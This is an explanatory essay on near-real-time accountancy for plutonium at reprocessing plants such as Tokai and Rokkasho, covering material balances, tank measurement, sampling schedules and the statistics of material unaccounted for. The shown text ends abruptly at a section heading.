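# Near-real-time accountancy for nuclear material, and whether it could be applied to AI accelerators

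## Why a plutonium plant needs more than a yearly balance

Near-real-time accountancy (NRTA) is a way of accounting for nuclear material in which the operator of a plutonium plant draws up a material balance every few days or weeks while the plant runs. The operator and outside inspectors test the series of balances for signs that plutonium has gone missing. The operator also still follows the older practice of drawing up one balance a year, after stopping the process and cleaning it out. Engineers developed NRTA from the late 1970s for reprocessing plants, which recover plutonium from used reactor fuel. Much of the practical experience comes from Japan. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep civil nuclear material out of weapons, has worked with NRTA at Tokai and prepared for it at the much larger Rokkasho plant.

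In principle, the same bookkeeping could cover other valuable stocks on a guarded site, such as the accelerators in a large data center (chips, such as GPUs, built for training and running AI models). How useful it would be there depends on which of the plutonium plant's difficulties a data center shares. Those difficulties start with the plant's chemistry.

### From fuel assemblies to powder

Spent fuel reaches a reprocessing plant in assemblies, which are bundles of metal tubes filled with uranium oxide. The reactor has turned a little of the uranium into plutonium. Each assembly has an identity number. A crane lifts it from the storage pond to a shear, which chops the tubes into short lengths. The pieces drop into nitric acid, which dissolves the fuel, and the empty pieces of tube, called hulls, become waste. The solution passes through a filter or centrifuge and collects in the input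 accountability tank. The operator makes the first accurate measurement of the plutonium there, according to *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), a review of forty years of inspections written for the US Department of Energy.

The solution flows from the input tank into extraction equipment, which at Rokkasho consists of tall "pulsed columns". In this equipment, a solvent draws the uranium and plutonium away from the radioactive waste products and then separates the uranium from the plutonium. An evaporator concentrates the plutonium solution. Finally, a conversion plant mixes it with uranium and turns the mixture into mixed oxide (MOX) powder. The operator packs this powder, the raw material for new fuel, in canisters.

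An inspector can count the fuel assemblies at the front of a reprocessing plant and the sealed canisters at the back. Between them, the plutonium is loose, as solution or powder, so somebody has to measure it. Safeguards people call this a bulk-handling plant. To find the plutonium in a tank, the operator multiplies the volume of solution by the concentration in a sample, so 2,000 litres at 3 grams a litre would contain 6 kg. *Meeting timeliness requirements in reprocessing plants*, an IAEA paper from the early years of near-real-time accountancy, makes the same distinction. Checking the fuel pond and the product store is relatively simple, but the material flowing between them needs methods worked out for the particular plant.

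Even the volume is hard to measure. Operators bubble air through thin "dip tubes" into the liquid and read the back-pressure, which depends on the liquid's depth and density. Before Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), the company that owns Rokkasho, installed its input tank, the Japanese side built an exact copy at a demonstration facility to learn how it behaved. Even so, Ehinger and Johnson recount, commissioning revealed that metal sheaths around the dip tubes trapped the air bubbles and made the pressure gauges read incorrectly. JNFL had to cut the sheaths away at great cost. If nobody had noticed the error, it would have entered every later balance through the input figure.

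### The balance, and who checks it

The balance itself is one line of arithmetic. Its result has the name material unaccounted for, or MUF:

**MUF = opening inventory + inputs − outputs − closing inventory**

Suppose a plant starts the month with 120.0 kg of plutonium in its tanks and columns (the figures are invented). During the month, 640.0 kg enter through the input tank and 655.0 kg leave as product and waste. At the end of the month, the operator measures 103.5 kg still inside. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is then 120.0 + 640.0 − 655.0 − 103.5 = 1.5 kg. According to the records, the plant should hold 1.5 kg more than the operator found.

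That does not mean that anyone took it. All four figures are measurements with some error, and some plutonium clings to pipes and equipment where instruments can't measure it well. MUF is hardly ever zero, even when nothing has been taken, and it is often negative, meaning that the plant measured more plutonium than its records say it should have. Interpreting a MUF therefore requires a separate calculation of how large a MUF could plausibly result from measurement error alone.

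An operator can draw up a material balance only where it measures all the material that enters, leaves and stays. The operator and inspectors therefore divide the site into material balance areas. Typically, one area runs from the fuel pond to the input tank and the next covers the chemical process. This helps locate a discrepancy, and because the output of one area is the input of the next, one good measurement at the boundary can be used for both.

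*J-MOX Project*, by Chew, Emmer and colleagues, describes the roles of three parties in nuclear material accounting at J-MOX, the MOX fuel factory that JNFL is building next to the Rokkasho plant. JNFL, as operator, supplies the design information and runs the accounts. The state authority, the Japan Safeguards Office within the country's Nuclear Regulation Authority, is responsible for safeguards at the plant. The IAEA independently verifies what Japan declares. This separate check is needed because a national regulator worries about theft, perhaps by an employee, while the IAEA also has to allow for the possibility that the state itself wants the plutonium and that the operator is helping. Ehinger and Johnson therefore include, among the requirements for shared instruments at Rokkasho, assurance that the state and operator cannot combine their knowledge of the systems to defeat the IAEA's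 checks.

The IAEA bases its inspections on two numbers, the significant quantity and the timeliness goal. The significant quantity, 8 kg for plutonium, is roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. The timeliness goal is the time within which inspectors should detect a diversion. For separated plutonium it has traditionally been one month, because a state whose plutonium is already free of radioactive waste would need little time to make a weapon from it. Once a year, at the physical inventory verification, inspectors check all the material after the process has stopped. In between, at interim inventory verifications, they check the plutonium in loose form, solely to meet the timeliness goal.

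### Eight kilograms in a few hours

The faster plutonium moves through a plant, the worse a yearly balance fits these goals. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited's provisional operating plan of January 2026, *六ヶ所再処理施設およびＭＯＸ燃料加工施設 暫定操業計画*, projects 3.2 tonnes of plutonium from 400 tonnes of spent fuel. That is 8 kg per tonne, so each tonne of fuel sheared contains about one significant quantity.

The American plant at Barnwell was designed to handle 5 tonnes of fuel a day for 200 days a year. It would separate 40 kg of plutonium a day, or 8 tonnes a year, so a significant quantity (8 kg) would pass through it in just under five hours. At Rokkasho, the same quantity would take about six hours. JNFL's ratio gives 6.4 tonnes of plutonium a year at the plant's full capacity of 800 tonnes of fuel, close to the 6.6 tonnes in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant,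 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (2023).

| Plant | Spent fuel capacity | Plutonium per working day | Time to pass 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe (Germany) | 30 t a year | 1.5 kg | about 5 days |
| Tokai | 100 t a year | 4 kg | 2 days |
| Rokkasho, full capacity | 800 t a year | 32 kg | 6 hours |
| Barnwell, as designed | 5 t a day | 40 kg | just under 5 hours |

(The last two columns are arithmetic on the capacities that Ehinger and Johnson give. They assume 200 working days a year and 8 kg of plutonium per tonne of fuel, except at Karlsruhe, for which the two authors put the yearly product at about 300 kg.)

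Suppose someone at a plant of Rokkasho's size removes 8 kg of plutonium in the second week of the operating year. With a yearly balance, the loss can appear in the accounts only after the shutdown many months later, although the goal is to detect it within one month. Nearly a tonne of plutonium passes through the plant in every 30 days of operation. Stopping to clean out the process each month would give an earlier balance, but a plant designed to run continuously would then spend a good part of its year stopping and starting. NRTA is a compromise in which the operator takes the inventory while the process is running and accepts that some of it will be an estimate, in order to get a balance in time to be useful.

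A yearly balance is imprecise as well as late. Eight kilograms is one part in 800 of the plant's yearly 6.4 tonnes, and to reveal such a loss reliably, a balance would need measurements more accurate than that throughout the plant. Ehinger and Johnson write that everyone involved always recognized that the measurements available for verification could not statistically detect the diversion of a significant quantity from a commercial-scale plant. More frequent balances reduce the delay but do much less about the problem of scale, which is why Rokkasho also has a good deal of other surveillance.

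### From West Valley to Rokkasho

Timeliness was not always a problem. The IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant in 1969, at West Valley in New York State. The plant was commercial and processed its customers' fuel in short campaigns. After each one, the operator owed the customer a "material report" as the basis for payment, so the plant produced frequent balances for commercial reasons, without anyone having to ask for them. Customers often sent agents to watch the measurements and sometimes to analyse samples of their own. The IAEA's inspectors did much the same, mostly standing by and copying down readings from the operator's instruments.

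The Barnwell plant in South Carolina, ready by the late 1970s, was designed to run continuously for 200 to 250 days a year. Johnson and Ehinger (2010) point out in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* that a plant of that kind no longer has the breaks between campaigns in which the operator could run down or wash out the process and take an easy inventory. American national laboratories used Barnwell to try out instruments and ways of getting data to inspectors faster. But a presidential directive suspended commercial reprocessing in the United States in 1977, and the plant closed in 1983, so the IAEA never had to safeguard it in continuous operation.

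The problem then arose in Japan, where the Tokai plant, north-east of Tokyo, started up in 1978 with a capacity of about 100 tonnes of fuel a year. The United States convened the Tokai Advanced Safeguards Technology Experiment (TASTEX) to help the IAEA deal with it. The program produced NRTA and several techniques that NRTA later relied on: electronic pressure gauges in place of water columns for measuring volume, faster assay of plutonium concentration, and continuous monitoring of the solutions in the tanks. In *An integrated Near-Real-Time Materials Accountancy Safeguards system*, Sawahata, Ikawa and colleagues (1981) reported that the scheme under study would meet the IAEA's goals for both quantity and timeliness at Tokai, and that they had gone on to field tests and procedures for inspectors. This finding is compatible with the later verdict on Rokkasho because Tokai has an eighth of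 Rokkasho's capacity, so the same percentage error amounts to an eighth as many kilograms.

Routine use took another decade, and the sources disagree about when it began. Ehinger and Johnson date the first studies at Tokai to 1978 and implementation to 1991. *Meeting timeliness requirements in reprocessing plants* reports that NRTA has been in use, together with other methods, since late 1990. Its abstract does not name the plant, but it is probably Tokai, since Karlsruhe stopped operating that year. The few months' difference could easily be the gap between first trials and regular inspections. *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1* (Richet, 2014), an IAEA conference paper on the Tokai site, gives a date for the reprocessing plant that is harder to reconcile with these. It dates the introduction of NRTA to 1999 at the site's MOX fuel plant and to 2000 at the reprocessing plant.

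The later dates, 1999 for the MOX plants and 2000 for reprocessing, appear to refer to new software rather than the first use of NRTA. Richet, Norman and colleagues report in *25 years of NRTA as an IAEA Safeguards tool* that the IAEA had used NRTA at Japanese MOX plants since the mid-1990s, with a proprietary program, NMAX, that ran on an ageing database. The agency decided to replace it in 1997. In 1999 it redesigned the software in-house for two MOX plants, and the new system could for the first time hold algorithms specific to the Tokai reprocessing plant, which accounted for how the tanks' calibration errors are related. If the MOX plants already had NRTA in the mid-1990s, 1999 must be the year they got the rebuilt program, and 2000 is almost certainly the year reprocessing did. The sequence at Tokai would then be studies from 1978, use by inspectors from late 1990 or 1991, and a program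 made for the plant from 2000.

Ehinger and Johnson write that the 1991 version's software was not "inspector friendly" and that its results needed regular interpretation and follow-up. A more serious problem was that the operator had no reliable figures for its own measurement uncertainties, without which nobody can say whether a given MUF is large. The plant's age partly explains these problems. When the IAEA drew up a 28-item improvement plan for Tokai in 1987, the work showed how little the agency understood the plant's operations and how little say it had had in the design. Much of the equipment that engineers had added afterwards was unusable or inadequate.

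By then Japan had decided to build Rokkasho, and many outside the IAEA doubted that the agency could safeguard a plant eight times the size of Tokai. An international forum on Large Scale Reprocessing, LASCAR, studied the question from 1988 to 1992 with more than 50 specialists from France, Germany, Japan, Britain, the United States, the European Commission and the IAEA. The Japanese government paid for most of it. LASCAR recommended NRTA as a way to meet the timeliness goal, but said measurements had to become more accurate. It also advised the IAEA to put a laboratory on the site, to install unattended monitoring equipment, and to share the operator's instruments where space or money ran short, provided that inspectors could authenticate the data.

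The advice to share instruments was meant to save money, but Ehinger and Johnson found that sharing became difficult and expensive because most of the equipment had few or no authentication features, and engineers had to add them later. They recommended instead that the operator, the state and the IAEA each have their own systems wherever possible. By the time of their review, Rokkasho had more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras for safeguards.

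### The Japanese plants in 2026

None of this equipment has yet monitored a year of commercial production. As of September 2026, neither of Japan's two reprocessing plants was separating plutonium.

The Japan Atomic Energy Agency, which operates the Tokai plant, decided in 2014 to scrap it because it could not easily meet the stricter safety rules that followed the Fukushima accident (The Japan Times, 2018). The same year, according to Richet, the IAEA extended NRTA to the conversion facility, the last of the site's four main plutonium plants to get it.

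Rokkasho has been under construction since 1993, and JNFL originally meant to finish it in 1997, according to Reuters' *Japan Nuclear Fuel says reprocessing plant completion delayed due to screening process*. The plant has run tests with real spent fuel but has never entered commercial service. Its official completion date is now fiscal year 2026, which ends in March 2027. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) counted 27 postponements by May and quoted the governor of Aomori, where the plant stands, as saying that completion "will definitely be delayed" again. The national government's spokesman held to the deadline.

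The regulator's paperwork gives the governor some support. JNFL finished presenting its detailed design to the Nuclear Regulation Authority in June and allowed itself three to four months to prepare an amended application, according to Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited's progress statement, *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況* (2026). It had not yet submitted the application on 7 September. Nuclear Regulation Authority's *日本原燃株式会社 設工認申請の対応状況に係る審議結果* (2026), the record of that day's review meeting, shows that the regulator's staff asked JNFL to continue its supporting explanations, clarify how a trial run before completion would fit the rules, and specify where substitute checks would replace actual inspections. JNFL agreed to all three requests. After approval, it must still hold safety drills and connect new equipment to old, all by March, so another delay looks more likely than not.

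Even on the official timetable, the plant will not produce plutonium until some time after it is completed. JNFL plans no reprocessing in fiscal 2026. It plans to reprocess 70 tonnes of fuel and recover 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the second half of fiscal 2027 (October 2027 to March 2028), and to reprocess 400 tonnes of fuel, half the plant's capacity, in fiscal 2030. The first test of NRTA at anything near the rates in the table is therefore several years away.

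J-MOX is further behind. According to Chew and colleagues, construction began in October 2010, stopped after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and resumed on the main building only in September 2022. Aomori Prefecture (2024) put the plant at about 17 percent complete at the end of July 2024. The following month JNFL moved the completion target to fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *Further delay to Japanese reprocessing and MOX plants*. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) interprets JNFL's plan to mean that the first fuel is not due until fiscal 2030. If both schedules hold, Rokkasho will have separated about 2.7 tonnes of plutonium by March 2030, more than 300 significant quantities, before J-MOX has turned any of it into fuel.

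## Taking an inventory while the plant runs

To draw up a balance without stopping the plant, the operator has to determine how much plutonium is inside the equipment while much of it is still moving. At Rokkasho's full capacity, about 1.3 kg of plutonium would pass through the process every hour. If the operator reads one tank at noon and the next at one o'clock, plutonium transferred between them in that hour can be counted twice or missed. The operator therefore declares a cut-off time, a single moment to which all the measurements of one inventory refer.

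### Choosing the moment

Some moments are much better than others for taking an inventory, because plutonium is fairly easy to measure in a calibrated tank but not in a pipe, a pump or a boiling evaporator. Ehinger and Johnson report that Tokai needed operating rules for setting the cut-off time, mainly so that as much material as possible would be in calibrated tanks. Rokkasho's planners followed the same rule. In practice it probably means letting a batch finish its transfer before taking the readings.

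Collecting the readings for a given moment was slow work at Tokai, because the plant was old and only partly digital, and no instrument sent its data straight to the accountancy office.

The operator can't always choose the day of the inventory. Inspectors used to verify Tokai's interim inventories on fixed days, according to *The Effort for the nuclear material recovery from the reprocessing process* (Kato, Shimizu and colleagues, 2023), a paper by staff of the plant's operator. The checks became random when Japan began moving to a new inspection regime in September 2004. An operator who knows the date well ahead can arrange its transfers so that the tanks are full and the pipes nearly empty. With less warning, more of the plutonium is likely to be in places where it is hard to measure, so more of the total has to be estimated. Tokai ran under random checks for only about three years, because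 it stopped reprocessing in 2007.

### One tank, from pressure to kilograms

Most of the inventory is in tanks, and the operator calculates the contents of each one in the same way. The pressure in a dip tube depends on both the depth and the density of the liquid, so the operator can't work out either from one tube. A common arrangement has three tubes. One ends near the bottom of the tank, the second a known distance higher, and the third in the gas above the liquid.

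Here is the calculation for a tank of plutonium solution, with invented figures:

1. **Density.** The two submerged tubes end 0.25 m apart, and their pressures differ by 2,698 pascals. Dividing by gravity (9.81) and by the distance gives 2,698 ÷ (9.81 × 0.25) = 1,100 kg per cubic metre.
2. **Depth.** The pressure in the bottom tube exceeds the pressure in the gas by 21,582 pascals. The liquid above the tube's end is therefore 21,582 ÷ (9.81 × 1,100) = 2.00 m deep.
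3. **Volume.** According to the tank's calibration table, a depth of 2.00 m corresponds to 3,000 litres.
4. **Concentration.** The laboratory finds 5.00 g of plutonium per litre in a sample.
5. **Plutonium.** 3,000 × 5.00 = 15,000 g, or 15.0 kg.

The uncertainty of a tank measurement depends heavily on the quality of the pressure gauge. *Generic Quantitative Process Monitoring and Accountability Methodology for Fuel Cycle Facilities* (Cipiti, Severynse and colleagues, 2015) puts the uncertainty of electronic gauges used for level, density and volume at 0.05 to 1 percent. In the tank above, that would be 1.5 to 30 litres, or 7.5 to 150 g of plutonium. Rokkasho has the best kind of gauge on its 12 most important vessels, where Ehinger and Johnson report a volume uncertainty of 0.05 percent during commissioning. Another 80 vessels have mostly ordinary industrial instruments, whose signals the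 inspectors share with the operator.

The fourth step takes the longest because someone has to mix the tank, draw a sample, send it to a laboratory and wait for the result. At Rokkasho the sample travels in a "jug", a small cartridge with an evacuated vial inside. A needle pierces the vial's seal, the vacuum draws in solution from the tank, and pneumatic pipes carry the jug to the laboratory at 20 metres a second.

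The sample also has to be representative of the solution in the tank. If some of its water evaporates on the way to analysis, the solution appears richer in plutonium than it is. At the small German plant at Karlsruhe, inspectors discovered that the operator was filtering samples before analysis, so the measurements left out any plutonium in undissolved fuel particles. Ehinger and Johnson consider these quantities very small, though virtually impossible to determine.

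Laboratories measure the concentration in two main ways, which *Aqueous Processing Material Accountability Instrumentation* (Bean, 2007) surveys for designers of future plants. The quicker one is K-edge densitometry. The instrument passes gamma rays or X-rays through the solution at energies just below and just above plutonium's K-edge, the energy at which it suddenly absorbs much more strongly. Each element has its K-edge at a different energy, so the size of the drop in transmission indicates how much plutonium is in the beam. A hybrid version also measures the X-rays each element emits when stimulated, which helps with solutions that contain both uranium and plutonium. A laboratory near the Karlsruhe plant developed both instruments because inspectors there needed faster results.

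The other method is mass spectrometry. The instrument turns part of the sample into ions, accelerates them and sorts them by mass. In a variant called isotope dilution, the chemist first adds a known amount of an isotope that is rare in the sample. The ratio of the added isotope to the others then gives the quantity of plutonium.

Neither instrument normally sits in the tank. Johnson and Ehinger point out that the in-tank gauges measure volume and density in real time, but not concentration. In *Advanced Safeguards Approaches for New Reprocessing Facilities* (2007), Durst, Therios and colleagues listed on-line assay of process solutions, accurate to 1 percent or better, among the things that reprocessing safeguards still needed. By 2015, optical probes, which identify dissolved metals by the light they absorb, had come close to that accuracy. Cipiti and colleagues cite work in which the probes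 measured uranium and plutonium to within 1 to 2 percent in seconds.

An operator can quickly estimate the plutonium concentration from the solution's density, which rises with the amount of dissolved metal. *Meeting timeliness requirements in reprocessing plants* includes "density correlations" among the methods in use since 1990, presumably for this reason. But uranium and acid also raise the density, so the correlation can only work where their proportions are known. Some measure of concentration is needed because the tank's level would not change if someone drew off plutonium solution and replaced it with the same volume of something else.

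### Calibrating the tanks

The third step of the calculation relied on a table that converts depth to volume. Engineers make this table by adding liquid to the tank in known portions from a measuring vessel and recording the pressure after each one. The dimensions on a drawing aren't accurate enough, because a real tank has pipes and other fittings inside and its walls are never perfectly regular.

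Rokkasho's control system monitors hundreds of vessels that the operator has to calibrate. The IAEA judged that just under 100 of them mattered for safeguards, and took part in their calibration. For the least important, it derived its own equations from the operator's data. For the next group, inspectors watched at least one complete filling and recorded the readings themselves, and for the most important they followed three fillings. Ehinger and Johnson describe the work as "cumbersome, slow, and resource intensive", and foresee trouble in repeating it. In many cases the engineers set up their measuring vessels inside the concrete cells that house the tanks, and the operator has since closed those cells. Any later calibration has to add the liquid from outside, through pipes that the engineers may not have used the first time. If a few litres stay behind in one of those pipes, the tank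 will seem to have changed when it hasn't. Ehinger and Johnson would have preferred permanent calibration equipment.

The metal sheaths in the input tank held the dip tubes steady during mixing, but they could also distort the depth measurement, so JNFL cut them out at the IAEA's request. A 1 percent error in depth would change the result for the tank in the example by about 150 g. If the same error recurred at every filling, the accounts would be off by 30 kg after 200 fillings.

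Calibration continues after a plant starts up, and even after it stops. In June 2022 Tokai's operator began clearing out the nuclear material left in the plant, as the first step in dismantling it. Kato and colleagues report that before starting, the operator checked the calibration of the tanks it would use for accounting and shared the results with the Japanese regulator and the IAEA.

### Columns, evaporators and pipes

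Some of the plutonium is in equipment that can't be measured the way a tank can. In a pulsed column, a watery solution and an oily solvent flow past each other, and plutonium moves from one to the other. The proportions change with height and operating conditions, so a single sample would be a poor guide to the whole column. The plutonium evaporator is also hard to measure, because its contents keep changing while it runs.

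For this equipment, the operator uses an algorithm that estimates the plutonium inside from measurements such as feed concentration, flow rates and temperature. The algorithm has to come from experiments, so JNFL built scale models of its extraction equipment, including a pulsed column, and of its evaporator to develop and test its algorithms. Johnson and Ehinger call this a "valuable and appreciated effort". Cipiti and colleagues doubt that any such algorithm will estimate the plutonium to better than 3 to 5 percent.

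Whether that is good enough depends on how much plutonium the equipment holds. Take the invented plant that ended its month with 103.5 kg inside. The operator might have arrived at that total as follows:

| Where the plutonium is | Amount | How the operator gets the figure | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tank worked out above | 15.0 kg | Level, density and sample | 0.01 to 0.15 kg |
| Other calibrated tanks | 68.0 kg | Level, density and sample | 0.03 to 0.7 kg |
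| Evaporator | 16.0 kg | Algorithm | 0.5 to 0.8 kg |
| Pulsed columns | 3.0 kg | Algorithm | 0.1 to 0.15 kg |
| Pipes, pumps and sampling pots | 1.5 kg | Flow rates and drawings | Hard to say |
| **Total** | **103.5 kg** | | |

(The amounts are invented. The errors apply the percentages given by Cipiti and colleagues: 0.05 to 1 percent for tanks, counting only the volume, and 3 to 5 percent for algorithms.)

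The columns are probably the hardest item in the table to measure, but they matter least of the items with a known error. Hakkila, Barnes and colleagues (1989) calculated in a Los Alamos National Laboratory study, *Near-real-time verification approaches for the process area of reprocessing plants*, that estimates of the material in the extraction equipment may add an insignificant amount to the uncertainty of the balance, compared with the measurements of transfers and tanks. Cipiti and colleagues accept an error of 3 to 5 percent for the separation equipment because it holds so much less material than the tanks before and after it.

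That argument doesn't apply to the evaporator. In 1995 Los Alamos and JNFL simulated a complete operating cycle at Rokkasho, from start-up to flush-out. Coulter, Burr and colleagues, in *Estimating reprocessing plant in-process inventories by simulation*, found that the columns and the evaporator determine how quickly the plant responds to a change in the feed, but that most of the plutonium is in the evaporator and the tanks. An error of a few percent there can amount to a large fraction of a kilogram. If JNFL could have built only one scale model, the evaporator would have been the better choice.

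The inventory also includes hold-up, the material that stays in pipes, pumps and other equipment. The operator can estimate it from the flow and the engineering design, or indirectly from measurements in a neighbouring vessel. Each way of running the plant needs a separate estimate, because a pipe holds more plutonium when the solution flowing through it is more concentrated. A scale model is less help with a building full of pipework. Johnson and Ehinger advise future designers to keep plants compact and avoid excessive piping.

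Kato and colleagues recall that the inventory in the process at Tokai was relatively easy to estimate when the plant ran 24 hours a day with a constant, uniform flow. A concentration measured in one place was then a fair guide to the solution nearby. In the 2022 clear-out, by contrast, staff dissolved leftover fuel powder, sent the solution through plant equipment that contained nitric acid, and then rinsed it through. The operator expected the concentration to differ between the upstream and downstream ends, both when the solution first entered and when the rinse followed.

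Suppose a stretch of equipment holds 500 litres of solution, and the plutonium concentration falls evenly from 2 g per litre at the upstream end to zero at the downstream end. The stretch contains 0.5 kg of plutonium, but an operator would declare 1 kg if they applied the upstream sample to the whole volume, or none if they used the downstream sample. Tokai dealt with this by adding a sampling point. It sent the authorities an interim balance every month during the operation, and voluntarily declared the contents of some additional tanks. Its operator expects the same difficulty in later stages of decommissioning, and any running plant has a similar problem whenever it starts, stops or changes its feed.

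### Powder in gloveboxes

Rokkasho turns its solutions into MOX powder at the end of the process, where there are no liquid levels to measure. The powder moves through a line of gloveboxes, sealed cabinets that workers reach into through built-in gloves, and some of it settles on surfaces. The planners saw early that this part of the plant would need its own methods. *Evaluation and development plan of NRTA measurement methods* (1995) compared techniques for both powder and solutions on performance, reliability, maintenance and cost.

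The result was the Plutonium Inventory Measurement System, which consists of 142 neutron detectors mounted on the gloveboxes. Plutonium gives off neutrons continuously, mainly because atoms of its isotope plutonium-240 split spontaneously. More plutonium means more neutrons, so a computer can convert the counts into an amount. The conversion depends on the mixture of isotopes, because powder with more plutonium-240 gives off more neutrons per gram. The mixture is determined from the solution that fed the line. The computer combines all the signals to calculate how the plutonium and uranium are distributed along the line and how much is in each glovebox.

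To calibrate the system, staff put known amounts of plutonium into the gloveboxes and adjusted the calculation to match. The system can produce an inventory at any cut-off time without anyone opening a glovebox, and at the yearly inventory it shows how much powder remains after cleaning. However, Cipiti and colleagues put its uncertainty at around 6 percent, so if the line held 20 kg of plutonium, the figure could be off by about 1.2 kg. A separate set of neutron detectors covers the canisters in temporary storage beside the line.

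### Hourly, monthly or every ten days

The Barnwell plant tried the shortest interval between inventories. *In-process inventory estimation in a reprocessing facility for near-real-time accounting*, a paper from the company that ran the plant, reports that engineers there closed a balance every hour during demonstration runs. They used a computer to work out the inventory from readings and analyses that the control room was already collecting, so they did not need to stop the process or take special samples.

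The paper puts the technique's sensitivity at 2 to 5 percent of the normal process inventory, or 2 to 5 kg for a plant with 100 kg inside. At Barnwell's design rate, only about 1.7 kg of plutonium would have passed through in an hour, so a thief could have taken an hour's output without the next inventory clearly showing it. Hourly balances can catch a large loss quickly, but to detect smaller ones the operator would have to look at many balances together. Barnwell never went into commercial operation, so the method still had to be proven with a regular flow of plutonium from spent fuel.

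Tokai took a monthly inventory while it was running, to match the timeliness goal for separated plutonium. The original plan for Rokkasho also called for monthly inventories, but the plant's sampling system made this difficult.

The system has 23 sampling benches in six buildings. Each bench can draw from up to 24 vessels, but the system can sample only a few vessels at the same time, and the operator has to program the sequence well in advance. To check a monthly inventory, the IAEA needs samples from enough randomly chosen vessels, all taken close to the cut-off time, because in a running plant a late sample may come from a different solution. JNFL did extensive planning and simulation tests, but Ehinger and Johnson conclude that the system was too inflexible to provide these samples.

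Rokkasho's planners dealt with the difficulty of sampling by planning more frequent inventories, about every ten days, with fewer samples each time. Suppose inspectors need 30 samples a month and the system can deliver only 10 before the tanks' contents have moved on. One inventory a month would leave them 20 samples short, but three would provide all 30. Each inventory is checked less thoroughly, but anyone concealing a loss for the whole month has to evade all three checks.

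The sources differ on how this fits into the accounts. Cipiti and colleagues describe a monthly balance for which inspectors sample a random subset of vessels every ten days. Ehinger and Johnson describe checking the in-process inventory itself about three times a month. In either case, the operator must have inventory data ready about every ten days.

The product tank is another obstacle to taking balances much more often than every ten days. Cipiti and colleagues put its cycle at five days, and the operator gets an accurate output figure only after sampling a batch and waiting for the laboratory's results. A daily balance that relied on that figure would be at least five days late. At full capacity, about 160 kg of plutonium would pass through Rokkasho in those five days, far too much to leave to a rough estimate. For daily or hourly balances, the three laboratories behind the paper therefore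 propose flow meters, level gauges and optical probes, accepting a larger error in return for speed.

The intervals compare as follows for a plant of Rokkasho's size:

| Interval | Inventories in 200 working days | Plutonium passing through in between | Main burden on the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1 | 6,400 kg | Stopping the process and flushing it out |
| Monthly | 6 or 7 | 960 kg | A rush of sampling, analysis and data collection around one moment |
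| Every ten days | 20 | 320 kg | Smaller rushes three times a month, with transfers and sampling planned around each |
| Hourly | 4,800 | 1.3 kg | Computerised measurement throughout the plant |

(The second and third columns are arithmetic, at 32 kg of plutonium per working day.)

None of these sources gives a cost for any of the intervals. The plant in the Barnwell paper already had a computerised measurement system, so the paper's description of its technique as coming "without cost" can only refer to the extra cost of each inventory. A plant without such a system would have to pay for one first. After that, more frequent inventories would add little cost, as long as the operator accepts the samples the control room already takes.

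For each inventory that relies on laboratory samples, the operator has to schedule transfers so that the tanks are in a good state at the cut-off time, book the sampling benches, and have enough laboratory staff to produce results while they are still useful. The operator can instead drain the process more often. The American government's H-Canyon plant at Savannah River does this every two months, according to Cipiti and colleagues, moving its material into vessels that staff can sample. The plant loses some production time but gets a much cleaner measurement than a running inventory would give.

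Preparing the plant may have been the biggest expense at Rokkasho. Ehinger and Johnson write that the operator carried the largest share of the burden, including changes to the process design, new equipment, adjusted calibration procedures and disrupted schedules. To declare an inventory almost immediately, at any time, the operator's accounting office needs a live connection to the plant's instruments. The IAEA began designing its own data system for Rokkasho much too late, and costly changes then had to be made to the format of the operator's declarations and the way they were sent.

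## Calculating the balance and its error

The operator can calculate MUF in seconds from the inventory and transfer figures, but interpreting it takes longer. The invented plant that was 1.5 kg short at the end of its month may have lost that much plutonium, or its input tank may have read about a quarter of a percent too high. To judge which is more plausible, the operator needs σMUF, the standard deviation of MUF that measurement error alone would produce. If the errors follow a normal distribution and nobody has taken any material, MUF will be within one σMUF of zero about two-thirds of the time.

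### Random and systematic error

Random error changes from one measurement to the next. A technician who analyses the same sample ten times gets ten slightly different answers, and their average is more reliable than any one of them. Systematic error stays the same, so averaging doesn't reduce it. If a tank's calibration table gives a volume 0.3 percent too high, every batch that passes through the tank looks 0.3 percent too large until someone recalibrates it.

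*Error model* describes how Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, simulates this in its software for testing material balances. The program draws a new random error for every measurement but a new systematic error only once per calibration. Both are percentages of the amount measured. Sandia's staff make an exception only for counting, which they treat as completely accurate.

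Random and systematic errors add up differently. Suppose 700 kg of plutonium enters a plant in 28 batches of 25 kg, and each measurement has a random error of 0.5 percent and a systematic error of 0.3 percent. For a single batch, the random error (0.125 kg) is larger than the systematic error (0.075 kg). But over many batches, some random errors are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel. Their total grows only with the square root of the number of batches, to 0.125 × √28 = 0.66 kg. The systematic errors all have the same sign, so they add up in full, to 28 × 0.075 = 2.1 kg.

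Laboratories usually quote one total uncertainty for each result, which is all a customer with a single sample needs. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) describes a "passionate discussion" at a 2010 meeting of experts, some of whom questioned why the agency listed random and systematic errors separately. The people who evaluate material balances answered that they could not work out the error of a sum without both. The experts agreed to add a column for the total and keep the separate columns for random and systematic errors.

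### The formula for σMUF

When errors are independent of each other, their squares add. For a plant with one input stream, one output stream and one inventory measurement, the formula derived in Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* comes to:

**σMUF² = I²(r²/n + s²) + O²(r²/n + s²) + (C₀² + C₁²)(r² + s²) − 2C₀C₁s²**

I and O are the total input and output for the period, and n is the number of equal batches in each. C₀ and C₁ are the opening and closing inventories. The random and systematic errors, r and s, are written as fractions and have separate values for the input, the output and the inventory. The formula divides r² by n because random errors partly cancel, but it does not divide s².

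The last term accounts for errors the two inventories may share. If a tank's table reads 2 percent too high, it inflates both the opening and closing inventories. MUF adds the opening inventory and subtracts the closing one, so most of the error cancels, or all of it if the tank holds the same amount both times.

### One month

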